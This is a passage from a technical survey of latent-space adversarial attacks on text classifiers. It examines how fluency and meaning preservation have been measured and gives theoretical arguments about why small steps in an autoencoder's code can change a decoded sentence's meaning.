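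Li and colleagues also measured the distance between the representations of original and adversarial texts. DiffuseDef reduced the average distance by only 15%, from 12.53 to 10.66. A small shift may be enough to bring a text back across the classifier's decision boundary. The defence also makes the classifier's output depend less on any single word, which may matter as much because an attacker has more trouble finding the words to replace. On AG News, TextFooler needed an average of 877 queries, up from 426.

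## Human and automatic judgements of the decoded sentences

An attack can have a high success rate even if its sentences read badly or change the meaning of the originals. Researchers have mostly measured fluency with language models. They have judged whether meaning is preserved with similarity scores and, less often, human raters. Almost every study asked its raters a different question.

### How fluent the sentences are

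Zhao, Kim and colleagues evaluated the output of their ARAE using forward and reverse perplexity. For forward perplexity, they trained a language model on real sentences and tested it on sentences that the ARAE had decoded from random noise. For reverse perplexity, they trained a language model on 100,000 generated sentences and tested it on real ones. Forward perplexity measures fluency, but a model that kept repeating one good sentence would do very well on it. Reverse perplexity reveals this repetition, because a language model trained on a single sentence predicts real text badly. When they gave the ARAE a fixed prior, it kept repeating itself and its reverse perplexity was 980.

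| Source of the sentences | Forward perplexity | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Real text | – | 27.4 |
| Language model | 18.8 | 90.6 |
| ARAE | 44.3 | 82.2 |
| Plain autoencoder | 87.8 | 97.3 |

A plain autoencoder has no generator, so its sentences were decoded from random draws from a Gaussian fitted to its codes. All the models were the same size. By forward perplexity, the ARAE was much more fluent than the plain autoencoder and much less fluent than the language model. The language model scored 18.8, below the 27.4 for real text. Its sentences were therefore more predictable than those people write, so lower perplexity does not always mean more natural text.

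The reverse measure slightly favours the ARAE, which Zhao, Kim and colleagues call surprising. It may depend on how they sampled from the language model. A language model turns a score for each possible next word into a probability, and a user can first divide the scores by a number $\alpha$, the temperature:

$$p(\text{word}) \propto \exp(\text{score}/\alpha)$$

Lowering the temperature makes the text more fluent but less varied, until at zero the model writes the same sentence every time. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, argue that comparing two models at one temperature can't show which is better if one has higher quality and the other has more diversity. This is the case in the table, where a higher temperature might have brought the language model's reverse perplexity below 82.2 while keeping its forward perplexity below 44.3.

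Caccia and colleagues compared text GANs with ordinary language models over a range of temperatures. On newspaper text, the language model beat every GAN they tested at every level of diversity. On artificial data, one GAN-like method matched the language model, but its training procedure was much more complicated. They did not test the ARAE.

*Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) later narrowed the gap. *ColdGANs* (2020), which starts from the pretrained language model T5, reports that a GAN outperformed ordinary training, apparently for the first time.

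These results are for random samples rather than adversaries. The adversarial search starts near a real sentence, which should help fluency, but it keeps whichever decoded sentence changes the classifier's label, and an odd sentence may be more likely to do that. The ARAE's 44.3 could therefore be too high or too low for its adversaries.

More fluent text can also be less faithful. Zhao, Kim and colleagues trained ARAEs to rewrite Yelp sentences with the opposite sentiment, and varied the weight on the adversarial term that shapes the space:

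| Model | Forward perplexity | BLEU against the original |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 31.9 | 37.28 |
| ARAE, weight 1 | 29.7 | 31.15 |
| ARAE, weight 10 | 27.7 | 20.18 |

As the weight rose, the text became slightly more fluent and shared much less wording with the original. Some of this drop in shared wording is intended, since changing the sentiment requires new words. The model with weight 10 also changed the sentiment most often.

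Crowd workers rated this last model's rewrites of 1,000 sentences. They gave them 3.8 out of 5 for naturalness and 3.7 for similarity, compared with 2.7 and 3.8 for a rival autoencoder. But they were told to judge similarity by sentence structure and disregard sentiment, so rewriting "hell no!" as "hell great!" could score well. The 3.7 is therefore not evidence that the rewrites preserved the meaning.

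### The 2018 pilot study

Zhao, Dua and Singh asked people about the adversaries themselves, though only in a pilot study. They picked 20 pairs of premise and hypothesis at random and generated two adversarial hypotheses for each, one against the LSTM classifier and one against the TreeLSTM. They collected four responses to each question:

| Question | Against the LSTM | Against the TreeLSTM |
|---|---|---|
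| Is the adversary grammatical? | 86% yes | 78% yes |
| Is it similar to the original? | 81% yes | 58% yes |

The paper also describes the second question as a choice of which adversary is closer to the original. These figures can't come from such a choice, because the shares would then add up to 100%, as they do in the corresponding study of handwritten digits (87% and 13%).

Each figure is based on four responses to each of 20 sentences, or 80 answers, so 81% and 58% are about 65 and 46 answers. People who read the same sentence tend to agree about it. If we therefore count 20 sentences instead of 80 answers, chance is a quite plausible explanation for the gap, though it would be an unlikely one if all the answers were independent.

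The study gives some support to the idea that sentences closer in latent space are closer in meaning. The average Δz was 0.14 for the LSTM and 0.26 for the TreeLSTM, and people found the TreeLSTM's adversaries less similar to the originals, but two averages can't establish a trend. It is more worrying that people judged the TreeLSTM's adversaries not similar to the originals in 42% of answers, even though 0.26 is less than 2% of the typical distance between two random noise vectors.

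Zhao, Dua and Singh report no ratings for the original hypotheses or for unperturbed reconstructions. Without these ratings, we can't tell how many of the "ungrammatical" answers (22%) are due to the search, and how many are due to strict raters or a decoder that makes mistakes even without perturbation.

The system looks much worse in the CAT-Gen paper, where Wang and colleagues print two of its outputs. One is the sentence about two married workers. In the other, "a girl is playing at a looking man" becomes "a white preforming is lying on a beach", which is ungrammatical and unrelated to the input. The inputs are also strange. A model may have written the one about the girl, but the paper doesn't explain where it came from. Wang and colleagues chose these outputs to illustrate a weakness, so the examples don't show how often the system fails like this.

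### Checking whether an adversary is valid

The pilot study did not collect the correct label for each new hypothesis, and validity depends on that label. Zhao, Dua and Singh give three adversaries for the premise "The man walks among the large trees" and the hypothesis "The man is lost in the woods", a pair whose correct label is neutral.

| Classifier | New hypothesis | Change in the classifier's label | Correct label for the new hypothesis |
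|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word embeddings | The man is lost at the woods. | Contradiction → neutral | Neutral |
| LSTM | The man is crying in the woods. | Neutral → contradiction | Neutral |
| TreeLSTM | The man is lost in a bed. | Neutral → contradiction | Contradiction |

The sentence about the bed is the adversary discussed earlier. It is invalid because the TreeLSTM's new label is arguably right, unless "bed" means a flower bed.

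In the first row, the simplest classifier mislabels the original hypothesis but correctly labels the sentence that the search found. This counts as a success because the search requires only that the two predictions differ. Of the three, only the sentence about crying is a valid adversary, since the premise doesn't rule it out.

The three adversaries for the premise about grilling do better, since all of them still contradict the premise and all three classifiers gave another label. Even "A man is winning a race" is therefore valid, though few people would call it similar to "The man is walking his dog". "The man is lost in a bed" shares five of its seven words with its original but is not valid. Asking whether two sentences are similar therefore can't replace asking whether the label still holds.

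### Human checks of later attacks

Wang and colleagues ran a much larger study of T3, the attack that adds a decoded sentence to a review or a paragraph. In the first of its two parts, 28 crowd workers compared 600 pairs of texts and chose the one of better quality. In each pair, one sentence was made by changing the root vector, which summarises the whole sentence, and the other by changing the vectors of individual words. At least five workers voted on each pair. The root version received 65.7% of the votes for reviews and 69.5% for question answering.

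This result favours changing a code for the whole sentence, but voters can prefer one of two texts even when both are bad. One sentence from the root version reads "Donald Trump networks regain a rating leads on american on 1985". The word version produced "She did for her ft in evening Donald Trump" in answer to a question about what Nikola Tesla did to his feet at night.

In the second part, 505 workers did the classifier's job. They judged the sentiment of reviews or answered questions about paragraphs, with and without the added sentence, and Wang and colleagues took the majority answer:

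| Task and measure | Original texts | Root vector changed | Word vectors changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, people's accuracy | 95% | 82% | 82% |
| Sentiment, BERT's accuracy | 70.3% | 36.3% | 0.7% |
| Questions, people's F1 score | 91.0 | 81.8 | 82.9 |

(The F1 score measures how far an answer's words overlap with those of the correct one. The two sentiment rows are not directly comparable on the original texts, because BERT had to predict a rating from one to five stars.)

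This design tests validity directly. People still gave the right answer for most of the altered texts while BERT's accuracy collapsed, which means that many of the attacks must have been valid. Human accuracy on sentiment fell by 13 points, which is not negligible, though Wang and colleagues describe the losses on both tasks as around 10%. They attribute much of the loss on the questions to ties between workers' answers, which they had broken at random. Breaking every tie in favour of the answer closest to the correct one raised the score from 82.9 to 89.2, but a fair comparison would break ties the same way for the original paragraphs. They also found that most of the wrong answers were not the one the attack had planted, and that the altered paragraphs were about 12 tokens longer, which may have made the task harder.

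None of these judgements tests whether a small change to the latent code preserves meaning, because nobody rated how close in meaning the added sentences were to their seeds.

Ren and colleagues checked by hand whether a reader would assign the generated reviews to the requested class. They accepted about three quarters of the 100 reviews checked for each setting, but do not say who the raters were, how many there were, or whether they knew which class to expect. With only 100 reviews, that figure could easily be off by eight points either way. They also did not judge similarity, because reviews written from scratch have no original to resemble.

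Their standard of fluency seems generous. They call the change from "read the novel" to "love the book" fluent, but in context it produced "I love the book some years ago". They report a perplexity of 2.79 for generated Rotten Tomatoes reviews, and 7.32 without the discriminators, but their formula leaves out the final exponential. If they used natural logarithms, the usual perplexities would be about 16 and 1,500. The discriminators therefore improved fluency far more than the printed figures suggest.

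Moraffah and Liu report no human ratings for S2B2-Attack. Besides similarity scores and perplexity, they used an automatic grammar checker, on which S2B2-Attack also did better than the 2018 system. They sensibly chose a similarity score other than BERTScore, because the attack optimises BERTScore, which therefore would not have been an independent measure.

Some of the published examples show why human judgement would still have been useful. The dataset labels a story about Bangkok's canals giving way to urban sprawl as science and technology. After the attack, BERT classifies it as business. A reader might well reject both labels and choose world news. BERT's answer is an error by the dataset's label, but it is weak evidence of fragility if that label was doubtful. Human ratings of the original texts would show how often the labels are doubtful.

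### Errors that come from reconstruction

A decoded sentence can lose the meaning of the input before any search begins. Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas (2024), in *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations*, give an extreme case. They encode news items from AG News with BERT and decode them with an LSTM. They train both together with a small classifier $c$ that predicts the topic $y$ from the code:

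$$R(x,\hat x) + \lambda\, L\big(c(\mathrm{enc}(x)),\,y\big)$$

Here $R$ is the reconstruction loss, $\hat x$ is the reconstruction, and $L$ is the classifier's loss. The second term rewards codes that record the topic. The attack then applies one step of the fast gradient sign method to the code, with $\epsilon=0.05$.

One input reports that American cyclists won three medals at the Athens Olympics. Even without perturbation, its reconstruction is a report on a cricket match between India and Australia. An item about Burundi seeking sanctions against rebels becomes one about Israeli troops killing two Palestinians in Gaza. Both reconstructions keep only the topic, sport in the first case and world news in the second. Sooksatra and colleagues acknowledge that the texts differ but point out that they are of the same type, which is roughly what the second term of the loss rewards.

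They count an attack as successful if the target classifier gives the reconstruction the same label as the input and the perturbed text a different one. The first condition improves on the 2018 search, in which a label change already caused by the reconstruction could count as a success. But this condition compares only the labels. The adversarial example for the cycling report would be an altered cricket report, and the attack could succeed even if the text never mentioned cycling.

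Sooksatra and colleagues note that only a few words at the end of their published adversaries changed. This is true when the adversary is compared with the reconstruction of the input, and it makes the attack look subtle, but a person who compared the adversary with the actual input would see two unrelated stories.

The path from input to adversary has two steps:

$$x \;\longrightarrow\; \hat x=\mathrm{dec}(z) \;\longrightarrow\; x^*=\mathrm{dec}(z^*)$$

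Only the second step, from $\hat x$ to $x^*$, depends on Δz. Comparing these two sentences tests whether a short latent distance preserves meaning, because any difference between $x$ and $\hat x$ arises at a distance of zero. For someone who wants to use $x^*$ as a rewording of $x$, the relevant comparison is between $x$ and $x^*$.

The pilot study compared $x$ with $x^*$, so its figure of 58% reflects both the reconstruction and the search. The search would account for almost none of the lost similarity if raters had found only 60% of the reconstructions similar to the inputs, but for most of it if they had found 95% similar. The ARAE's average reconstruction loss of 2.19 suggests that the reconstruction step matters. It means that the decoder gave the exact original sentence a probability of about 11% ($e^{-2.19}$, a geometric average), compared with 35% for the plain autoencoder. At that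 probability, greedy decoding may still return the original sentence, but it will often return a different one.

### What similarity scores miss

Automatic scores would allow these comparisons to be made with little effort if they measured the right thing. Most of these scores compare vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

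The simplest sentence vector is the average of the word vectors. It ignores word order, so "The dog is chasing the man" and "The man is chasing the dog" have a similarity of exactly 1, although the roles are reversed. Negation barely changes it. Suppose that the $n$ words of a sentence have vectors of length 1, all at right angles to each other, and that we add the word "not". The similarity between the two sentences is then

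$$\frac{n}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{n+1}}=\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+1}}$$

Adding "not" to the six-word sentence "The man is walking his dog" gives a score of 0.93. Replacing "dog" with "puppy" gives only 5/6, or 0.83, so a sentence that contradicts the original scores higher than one that nearly repeats it. Trained word vectors would help because they place "dog" close to "puppy", but they also tend to place opposites such as "good" and "bad" close together, since people use them in similar contexts.

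The problem is worse in longer texts. Adding one "not" to a 200-word review leaves the similarity at 0.998, so a fixed threshold that detects a negated hypothesis from SNLI could miss a negation in a film review, even if the negated word decides the sentiment.

The Universal Sentence Encoder and BERTScore are more sophisticated. BERTScore's word vectors depend on context, so they can reflect a change of roles or a nearby "not". But each method gives a single similarity score, and a high score does not guarantee that the new sentence kept the words that decide the label. Latent search turned "The man is walking his dog" into "The man is walking by the dog", which keeps the man, the dog and the walking but changes the relation between them. CAT-Gen changed "lacking in good directions" to "covered in good directions", a one-word change that reverses the opinion.

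A low score is also hard to interpret, since the output may be a loose paraphrase or may have lost the topic. Moraffah and Liu report that on film reviews, the 2018 system's output scored 0.51 for similarity to the originals, while the output of the four paraphrase-based attacks scored between 0.39 and 0.46. They suggest that paraphrasing imposes preset sentence structures, which can turn a statement into a question. That may be right, but it would be surprising if readers agreed that a system built for ten-word sentences preserved the content of a film review better than a paraphraser does.

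### Human re-evaluations and language-model judges

The ratings that Morris and colleagues collected for two synonym attacks are a useful standard for comparing latent search. But none of the latent-search studies above used the same question and scale, so we can't say which family of attacks preserves meaning better.

The T3 study comes closest to the design of *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, with one group of workers doing the task and another judging quality. A study that asked only about naturalness would give a fluent decoder high scores even for sentences whose correct label had changed.

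Language models can now answer such questions on a much larger scale, as GPT-4o did for Bethany and colleagues. Unlike cosine similarity, a language model can be asked a specific question, such as whether a negation has disappeared or who is doing what to whom. However, GPT-4o also wrote the rewrites in that study, so it may have missed its own mistakes when judging them, which could explain why it accepted added words like "reportedly". The human annotators agreed only moderately with each other, so even a model that matched one annotator perfectly would often disagree with another.

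In *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, human raters judged ordinary paraphrases as well as adversarial ones, which shows how much meaning ordinary paraphrasing loses. A similar control would have helped the 2018 pilot study. For latent search, the equivalent control is the unperturbed reconstruction.

For entailment, a judge could also label each new hypothesis against the premise without seeing the original hypothesis. This would catch "The man is lost in a bed", which a question about similarity might miss. But a language model used as the judge is itself an entailment classifier, and it will reject a valid adversary whenever it makes the same mistake as the target model.

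## Theory: why a small step in the latent space can change the meaning

In the 2018 pilot study, people often judged a sentence dissimilar to the original even though the search had moved the noise vector by less than 2% of the usual distance between two random noise vectors. Faulty reconstruction may explain some of those judgements, but a small move can also change the meaning in an autoencoder that reconstructs every training sentence perfectly. A few mathematical arguments show why.

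### Cells and borders

Consider a decoder that always returns the most probable sentence for a code:

$$\mathrm{dec}(z)=\arg\max_x\,\log p(x\mid z)$$

Each sentence then has a cell, the set of codes at which no other sentence is more probable. The output stays the same within a cell. At the border between two cells, their two sentences are equally probable, and the output switches abruptly from one to the other even when the probabilities change smoothly.

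Training cannot remove the jumps in the decoder's output. Text is discrete, so the output must change abruptly somewhere on the straight line from the code of "The man is walking his dog" to the code of "Two dogs are running". A decoder without jumps would return the same sentence for every code. Training can at most make the jumps small, so that "dog" becomes "puppy" and not "race".

Some autoencoders have cells by design. The vector-quantised VAE, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, replaces each vector from the encoder with the nearest of a finite set of prototypes, which divides the space into one region per prototype. In an ordinary text autoencoder, the cells are a side effect of decoding, and nobody chooses their borders. These cells probably explain why the ARAE produced the same sentence three times in a row during the move from one code to another.

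### How far a code can safely move

If the sentence probabilities change slowly enough, a code inside a cell has some room to move. Suppose that a move of length $r$ changes the log-probability of any sentence by at most $Lr$. The log-probabilities are then $L$-Lipschitz in the code. Suppose also that at the code $z$ the best sentence leads the runner-up by

$$m=\log p(x_1\mid z)-\log p(x_2\mid z)$$

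A move of length $r$ can lower the best sentence's log-probability by at most $Lr$ and raise that of any rival by at most $Lr$. The lead is therefore still at least $m-2Lr$, and the output cannot change as long as

$$r<\frac{m}{2L}$$

For example, let $m=0.2$, so that the best sentence is about 1.22 times as probable as the runner-up, and let $L=10$. The safe radius is then $0.2/20=0.01$, the width of a single shell in the 2018 search. These values are only illustrative. A smooth decoder guarantees only that some $L$ exists, and $L$ may be large, which would make the safe radius small.

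$L$ is likely to be larger for long texts because the log-probability of a text is a sum over its words. If each word's term can change by 1 per unit of distance, a ten-word sentence can have an $L$ of 10 and a 200-word review an $L$ of 200. With the same lead, the review's safe radius would be 0.0005.

The formula gives the worst case, and a cell can extend much further in most directions. In *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders*, Pathak, Jain and Berg (2026) built an autoencoder from a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 language model and added random noise to the autoencoder's codes. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.0, about the spread of the codes, left the decoded text almost unchanged, with a word similarity of 0.9994 to the text decoded without noise. The similarity was still 0.85 at a standard deviation of 1.5 but fell to 0.26 at 2.0.

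Such large moves can be harmless because each code has 229,376 numbers. The noise vector at 1.0 is nearly 480 long, but its component toward any given other code is typically only about 1. A search that chooses its direction, by following a gradient or the classifier's probabilities, could reach a border with a much smaller move.

The safe radius also applies only to the most probable sentence, whereas text autoencoders usually decode greedily. Suppose that a decoder gives the first word "A" a probability of 0.501 and "The" 0.499. After "The", one continuation has a probability of 0.6, which makes that whole sentence about 30% probable. After "A", the probability is spread over many continuations, and no other sentence is more than 10% probable. The most probable sentence then leads by at least about $\log 3$, or 1.1, in log-probability, so with $L=10$ it stays the most probable within a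 radius of 0.055. Greedy decoding still starts with "A". If the log-probability of a first word can change by 1 per unit of distance, a move of just over 0.002 could make it start with "The" instead.

Greedy decoding has a weaker guarantee of its own. Let $m_t$ be the lead of the best word over the next best at step $t$, and let the log-probability of each word change by at most $\ell$ per unit of distance. If the first word stays the same, the second step has the same context as before, and so on through the sentence. The output therefore cannot change within a radius of

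$$\min_t \frac{m_t}{2\ell}$$

A single close choice between two words sets the radius for the whole sentence. If $\ell=1$ and the decoder assigns probabilities of 0.40 to "walking" and 0.38 to "winning", the radius is about 0.026, however certain the decoder is about every other word.

### How one word redirects a sentence

In an autoregressive decoder, a close choice between words also affects every later word, so choosing "winning" can turn "his dog" into "a race". The code still influences each step, but the decoder now also gives high probability to things people usually win, and this can outweigh the code's influence.

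Pathak and colleagues saw how severe this effect can be in several versions of another autoencoder, built from the small language model Gemma 3. The versions differed in how many parameters the training could adjust. Doubling that number cut the average loss per word piece from 0.083 to 0.012, measured with the correct preceding text supplied at every step. But when the models had to continue from their own output, the share of documents they reproduced exactly fell from 30.6% to 0.4%. The model with the lower loss needed more word corrections, on average, than the documents had words. A low loss means only that the decoder gives the right word high probability when the preceding text is correct. The decoder may still rank a wrong word first at some steps, and the loss doesn't measure what happens after such a mistake. Both measures improved together in the Qwen model, so a lower loss doesn't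 always come with less accurate reproduction.

A border can also separate dissimilar sentences. Two sentences share a border if they are equally probable at some code and no other sentence is more probable there. The decoder learns these probabilities from a loss that rewards only the exact words of the input, so the sentences that complete "A man is playing" with "a guitar", "an accordion" and "an elephant" can all border one another.

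### Any sentence can have any code

Shen, Mueller and colleagues (2020), in *Educating Text Autoencoders*, turn this suspicion into a theorem about the adversarial autoencoder (AAE), which trains a discriminator to make the codes as a group resemble a fixed prior. They make three assumptions:

1. The encoder can give any sentence any code.
2. The decoder can represent any probabilities $p(x\mid z)$ whose logarithms are $L$-Lipschitz in $z$.
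3. The discriminator works so well that the codes of the $n$ training sentences look like random draws from the prior.

The last assumption lets them treat the codes as $n$ points $z_1,\dots,z_n$ that are fixed in advance. The encoder then has only to assign one point to each sentence. Their Theorem 1 is that the best achievable reconstruction objective,

$$\max_{G}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_G\big(x_i\mid \mathrm{enc}(x_i)\big),$$

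has the same value for every one-to-one assignment, where $G$ ranges over the permitted decoders.

The proof is a relabelling. Suppose that the assignment $\alpha$ gives sentence $x_i$ the code $z_{\alpha(i)}$, and let $G_\alpha$ be the best decoder for it. Now take any other assignment $\beta$. Under $\beta$, each sentence $x_i$ has the code that used to belong to some sentence $x_k$, where $k=\alpha^{-1}(\beta(i))$. Build a new decoder that gives $x_i$, at every point of the space, the probability that $G_\alpha$ gave to $x_k$:

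$$p_{G_\beta}(x_i\mid z)=p_{G_\alpha}(x_k\mid z)$$

Each sentence now has the same probability at its code as the sentence previously assigned to that code, so the objective has not changed. The new decoder is also permitted, because it only reassigns the old log-probability functions to different sentences, and none of them has become steeper. So $\beta$ can achieve an objective value at least as good as $\alpha$ can. The same argument in the other direction shows that $\alpha$ can do at least as well as $\beta$, so their best values are equal.

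Suppose an autoencoder encodes three sentences as the points 0, 1 and 5 on a line, with "The food was good" at 0. Whether "The food was great" is at 1 and "My flight left early" at 5, or the other way round, the training objective has the same value. A step from 0 towards 1 changes an adjective in the first case and the whole topic in the second.

The same relabelling works for the ARAE. It also works for the VAE, because the KL term depends only on the Gaussians and not on which sentence is assigned to each one. The VAE's random draws cause neighbouring sentences to be confused with each other, but if the decoder can represent any probabilities, this doesn't favour placing sentences with similar meanings together. The loss counts only the probability of the exact original, so confusing "good" with "great" raises it as much as confusing "good" with a sentence about an early flight.

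Real encoders don't satisfy the first assumption. A network with limited parameters tends to treat similar inputs similarly, and Shen and colleagues found that even an untrained encoder with random weights keeps many neighbours together. They suspect that training on the reconstruction loss alone leaves much of this initial order in place. They also note that their theory describes perfectly optimised models, not how training reaches them. Theorem 1 therefore shows that the objective gives no reason to expect order, but it doesn't predict that codes are scattered at random. Any order in a trained model must come from the network and the course of its training.

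Those sources can fail, as they did in a small experiment by Shen and colleagues. They generated five random sequences of 50 binary digits, then made 100 variants of each by flipping each digit with a probability of 0.2. On average, two variants of the same sequence differ in 16 digits and variants of different sequences in about 25, so the 500 sequences form five clear clusters. An AAE with two-dimensional codes learned to reconstruct all of them perfectly, and its discriminator could do no better than guess. The training had fully met its objective, yet the five clusters were mixed together in the latent space.

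### Stretching the space without changing the model

Theorem 1 moves sentences among fixed codes, but we can also move the codes themselves. *Pulling back information geometry* (Arvanitidis, González-Duque and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem for generative models in general. Let $g$ be a smooth, invertible map that distorts the latent space but preserves the prior, so that $g(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$. If we replace every code $z$ by $g(z)$ and the decoder $f$ by $f\circ g^{-1}$, which undoes the distortion before decoding, the new model generates the same data with the same probabilities.

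Rotations are maps of this kind that preserve distances, but some others change them. In a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, the density depends only on the distance from the centre, so we can turn each ring of points by a different angle without changing the distribution. Suppose we leave the ring at distance 1 in place, turn the ring at distance 1.1 by half a circle, and turn the rings in between by intermediate angles. The code $(1.1,0)$ moves to $(-1.1,0)$, so its distance from $(1,0)$ grows from 0.1 to 2.1.

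Such a swirl does not change an AAE's objective, provided that the networks can represent the new encoder and decoder. In a VAE the generated data stay the same, but the training objective may get worse, because the encoder can only produce Gaussians and a swirled Gaussian has a different shape. A cap on $L$ would also rule out the stronger distortions, since the decoder has to change faster where the swirl has squeezed the space, but it would still allow milder ones. The effect of a Δz of 0.2 therefore depends partly on which of many equally good models training found, even when the data and the architecture are the same.

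Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) generalize this point in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*. They prove that, for smooth decoders that never give two codes the same output, straight-line distances can be the same in all equivalent models only if the surface that the decoder traces out in the data space is flat (has zero curvature). Ordinary training does not force a text decoder's surface to be flat.

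### What denoising adds

If the objective gives no reason to place similar sentences together, one remedy is to change the objective. The denoising adversarial autoencoder (DAAE), which Shen and colleagues propose, corrupts each sentence before encoding it. A random process $C$ turns $x$ into a nearby $\tilde x$, for example by deleting words, and the decoder has to recover the original:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}}=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(x\mid\mathrm{enc}(\tilde x))\big]$$

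Four sentences are enough to show how a small step in the latent space can change the meaning: "The food was good", "The food was great", "My flight left early" and "My flight left late". In this example, the four available codes form two tight pairs that are far apart. The two codes in a pair are so close that the decoder must give nearly the same probabilities at both.

Without corruption, the loss is the same whichever sentences share a pair of codes. The decoder can at best give each of the two sentences a probability of 1/2, for a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.69. Now suppose the corruption replaces each sentence, half the time, with the other one on the same subject. If the two food sentences share a pair of codes, the original must be one of those two, and the loss is still 0.69. If a food sentence shares a pair with a flight sentence, the original could be any of the four. The decoder can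 then at best give each a probability of 1/4, and the loss rises to $\log 4$, or 1.39.

Shen and colleagues' Theorem 2 covers codes that are close without coinciding. If the codes within a pair are less than $\delta$ apart and all others more than $\zeta$ apart, the denoising objective is best when similar sentences share a pair, provided that $\delta$ is small enough. The two bounds in their proof give the condition

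$$\delta<\frac{2\log\sigma(L\zeta)+\log 2}{L},\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

With $L=10$ and $\zeta=1$, the codes in a pair must be within about 0.069 of each other.

Their Theorem 3 extends the idea to $n$ sentences in clusters of $K$, where the corruption replaces a sentence with a random member of its own cluster. The average log-probability of the original can then be at most

$$-\log K+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j\,\text{in different clusters}}\log\sigma\big(L\,\|\mathrm{enc}(x_i)-\mathrm{enc}(x_j)\|\big)$$

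Every term in the sum is negative, and a term is most negative when two sentences from different clusters have the same code. With $L=10$, the term is −0.69 at a distance of 0, −0.31 at 0.1 and only −0.007 at 0.5. A model that mixes the clusters therefore cannot reach a good value. But the penalty is close to zero once the clusters are a few tenths apart, so the bound does not favor placing related clusters next to each other. A search that leaves a cluster of restaurant reviews may reach sentences about hotels or about flights.

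The DAAE's results on the sequences of zeros and ones were consistent with the theorems. Shen and colleagues kept the same architecture but flipped each input digit with a probability of 0.2 during training. The five clusters occupied separate regions, and the model still reconstructed every sequence perfectly once they stopped flipping digits. Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 gave similar results.

Shen and colleagues flipped digits both to make the clusters and to corrupt the inputs. This favoured the method, because the corruption matched the structure that the model was supposed to find. In all these results, two texts count as similar if the corruption is likely to turn one into the other, or both into the same text. With real sentences, researchers have to choose a corruption, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the right choice depends on the task.

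Shen and colleagues chose to delete words at random, which treats sentences as similar if they share many words. Deleting the last word turns both "The food was good" and "The food was bad" into "The food was", so training favours placing these opposites close together. Deleting "not" turns "The man is not walking his dog" into the sentence it denies. A paraphrase such as "He has taken the puppy out" shares only the word "the" with either sentence, so training does little to place it near them. This limits what the DAAE's higher neighbour recall on real reviews shows about meaning, because they identified the neighbours by edit distance, which also depends on shared words.

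A better corruption for latent search would change the wording but preserve the meaning. If the encoder received a paraphrase and the decoder had to recover the original, training would favour placing paraphrases close together, by the same reasoning. SONAR's translation training does this to some extent, with a sentence in another language serving as the corrupted input. A user would still have to decide what counts as a paraphrase, and a corruption that sometimes dropped a negation would train the model to treat negation as noise.

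### Measuring a step by the change in the output

Another remedy leaves the training alone and changes how distance is measured in the latent space. If the latent space can stretch without changing what the model generates, it makes sense to measure a step by how much it changes the decoder's output. Geometers call this pulling back a metric, because it uses distance in the output space to define distance in the latent space.

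Measuring the change in the decoded sentence would not work. Inside a cell the sentence does not change, so every step there would have length zero, and at the border the change would be abrupt however short the step. Arvanitidis and colleagues use the decoder's probabilities instead, which do change smoothly. For a small step $\delta$, they measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions before and after it, which is approximately

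$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x\mid z)\,\|\,p(x\mid z+\delta)\big)\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}M(z)\,\delta, \qquad M(z)=J^{\top} I\, J$$

The matrix $J$ describes how the decoder's output parameters, such as its word probabilities, change with each coordinate of the code. The Fisher information matrix $I$ describes how much the output distribution changes with those parameters. A direction has length zero under $M$ if the decoder's output does not change along it, and is long if the output is very sensitive to it. The length of a longer route is the sum of the square roots of the divergences over many small steps, and the distance between two codes is the length of the shortest route between them.

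The swirl does not change this distance. Any distortion of the codes comes with a decoder that undoes it, so the outputs along the route, and therefore its length, stay the same. Syrota and colleagues prove that such distances agree between all equivalent models that meet their conditions. They also trained 30 models from different random starts and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of images in each. The pulled-back distances varied much less from model to model than the straight-line ones. The same was true for photographs of faces, where they used an ordinary VAE that is not guaranteed to meet all the conditions.

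Most of the evidence comes from data other than text. In *Latent Space Oddity* (2017), images along a straight path between two handwritten digits changed abruptly from one digit to the other, while those along the shortest path under a pulled-back metric changed more smoothly. Arvanitidis and colleagues tested their version on digits, recordings of a person walking, and film preferences. In the walking data, a straight line produced implausible poses where it crossed a region without training examples, and the shortest path avoided that region. The shortest path avoids such regions only if the decoder is uncertain there, which Arvanitidis and colleagues consider the main practical obstacle. A fluent text decoder may well be confident about a sentence it generates from a code unlike any in its training data.

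The method should carry over to text in principle, because the divergence between two distributions over sentences splits into a sum over words:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x\mid z)\,\|\,p(x\mid z')\big)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x\mid z)}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_t\mid x_{<t},z)\,\|\,p(x_t\mid x_{<t},z')\big)$$

Here $x_{<t}$ stands for the words before position $t$. One could estimate the sum by sampling sentences at $z$ and comparing the probabilities the decoder gives each word at $z$ and at $z'$.

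Nobody seems to have tested this on sentences decoded from a latent code. In *Riemannian Normalizing Flow on Variational Wasserstein Autoencoder for Text Modeling*, Wang and Wang (2019) trained a text autoencoder with a curved latent space, but they derived the curvature from a code's distance to 20 cluster centres rather than from the decoder's output. Their curved space lowered perplexity on newspaper text only slightly compared with an ordinary flow, from 67.3 to 66.1, and they did not check whether distances in it match differences in meaning.

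The closest test on language comes from steering, which changes a language model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal state. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the pulled-back metric to find the step that changes a verb's form, say from "run" to "running", while disturbing the other next-word probabilities as little as possible. Replacing the metric with Euclidean distance increased the disturbance in 80% of cases on GPT-2 Small, 70% on Llama-3-8B and 87% on Qwen3-8B. So straight-line distance is a poor guide to the effect of a step inside these models as well. However, the experiment measures only the effect on the next word, while a latent search depends on the whole sentence.

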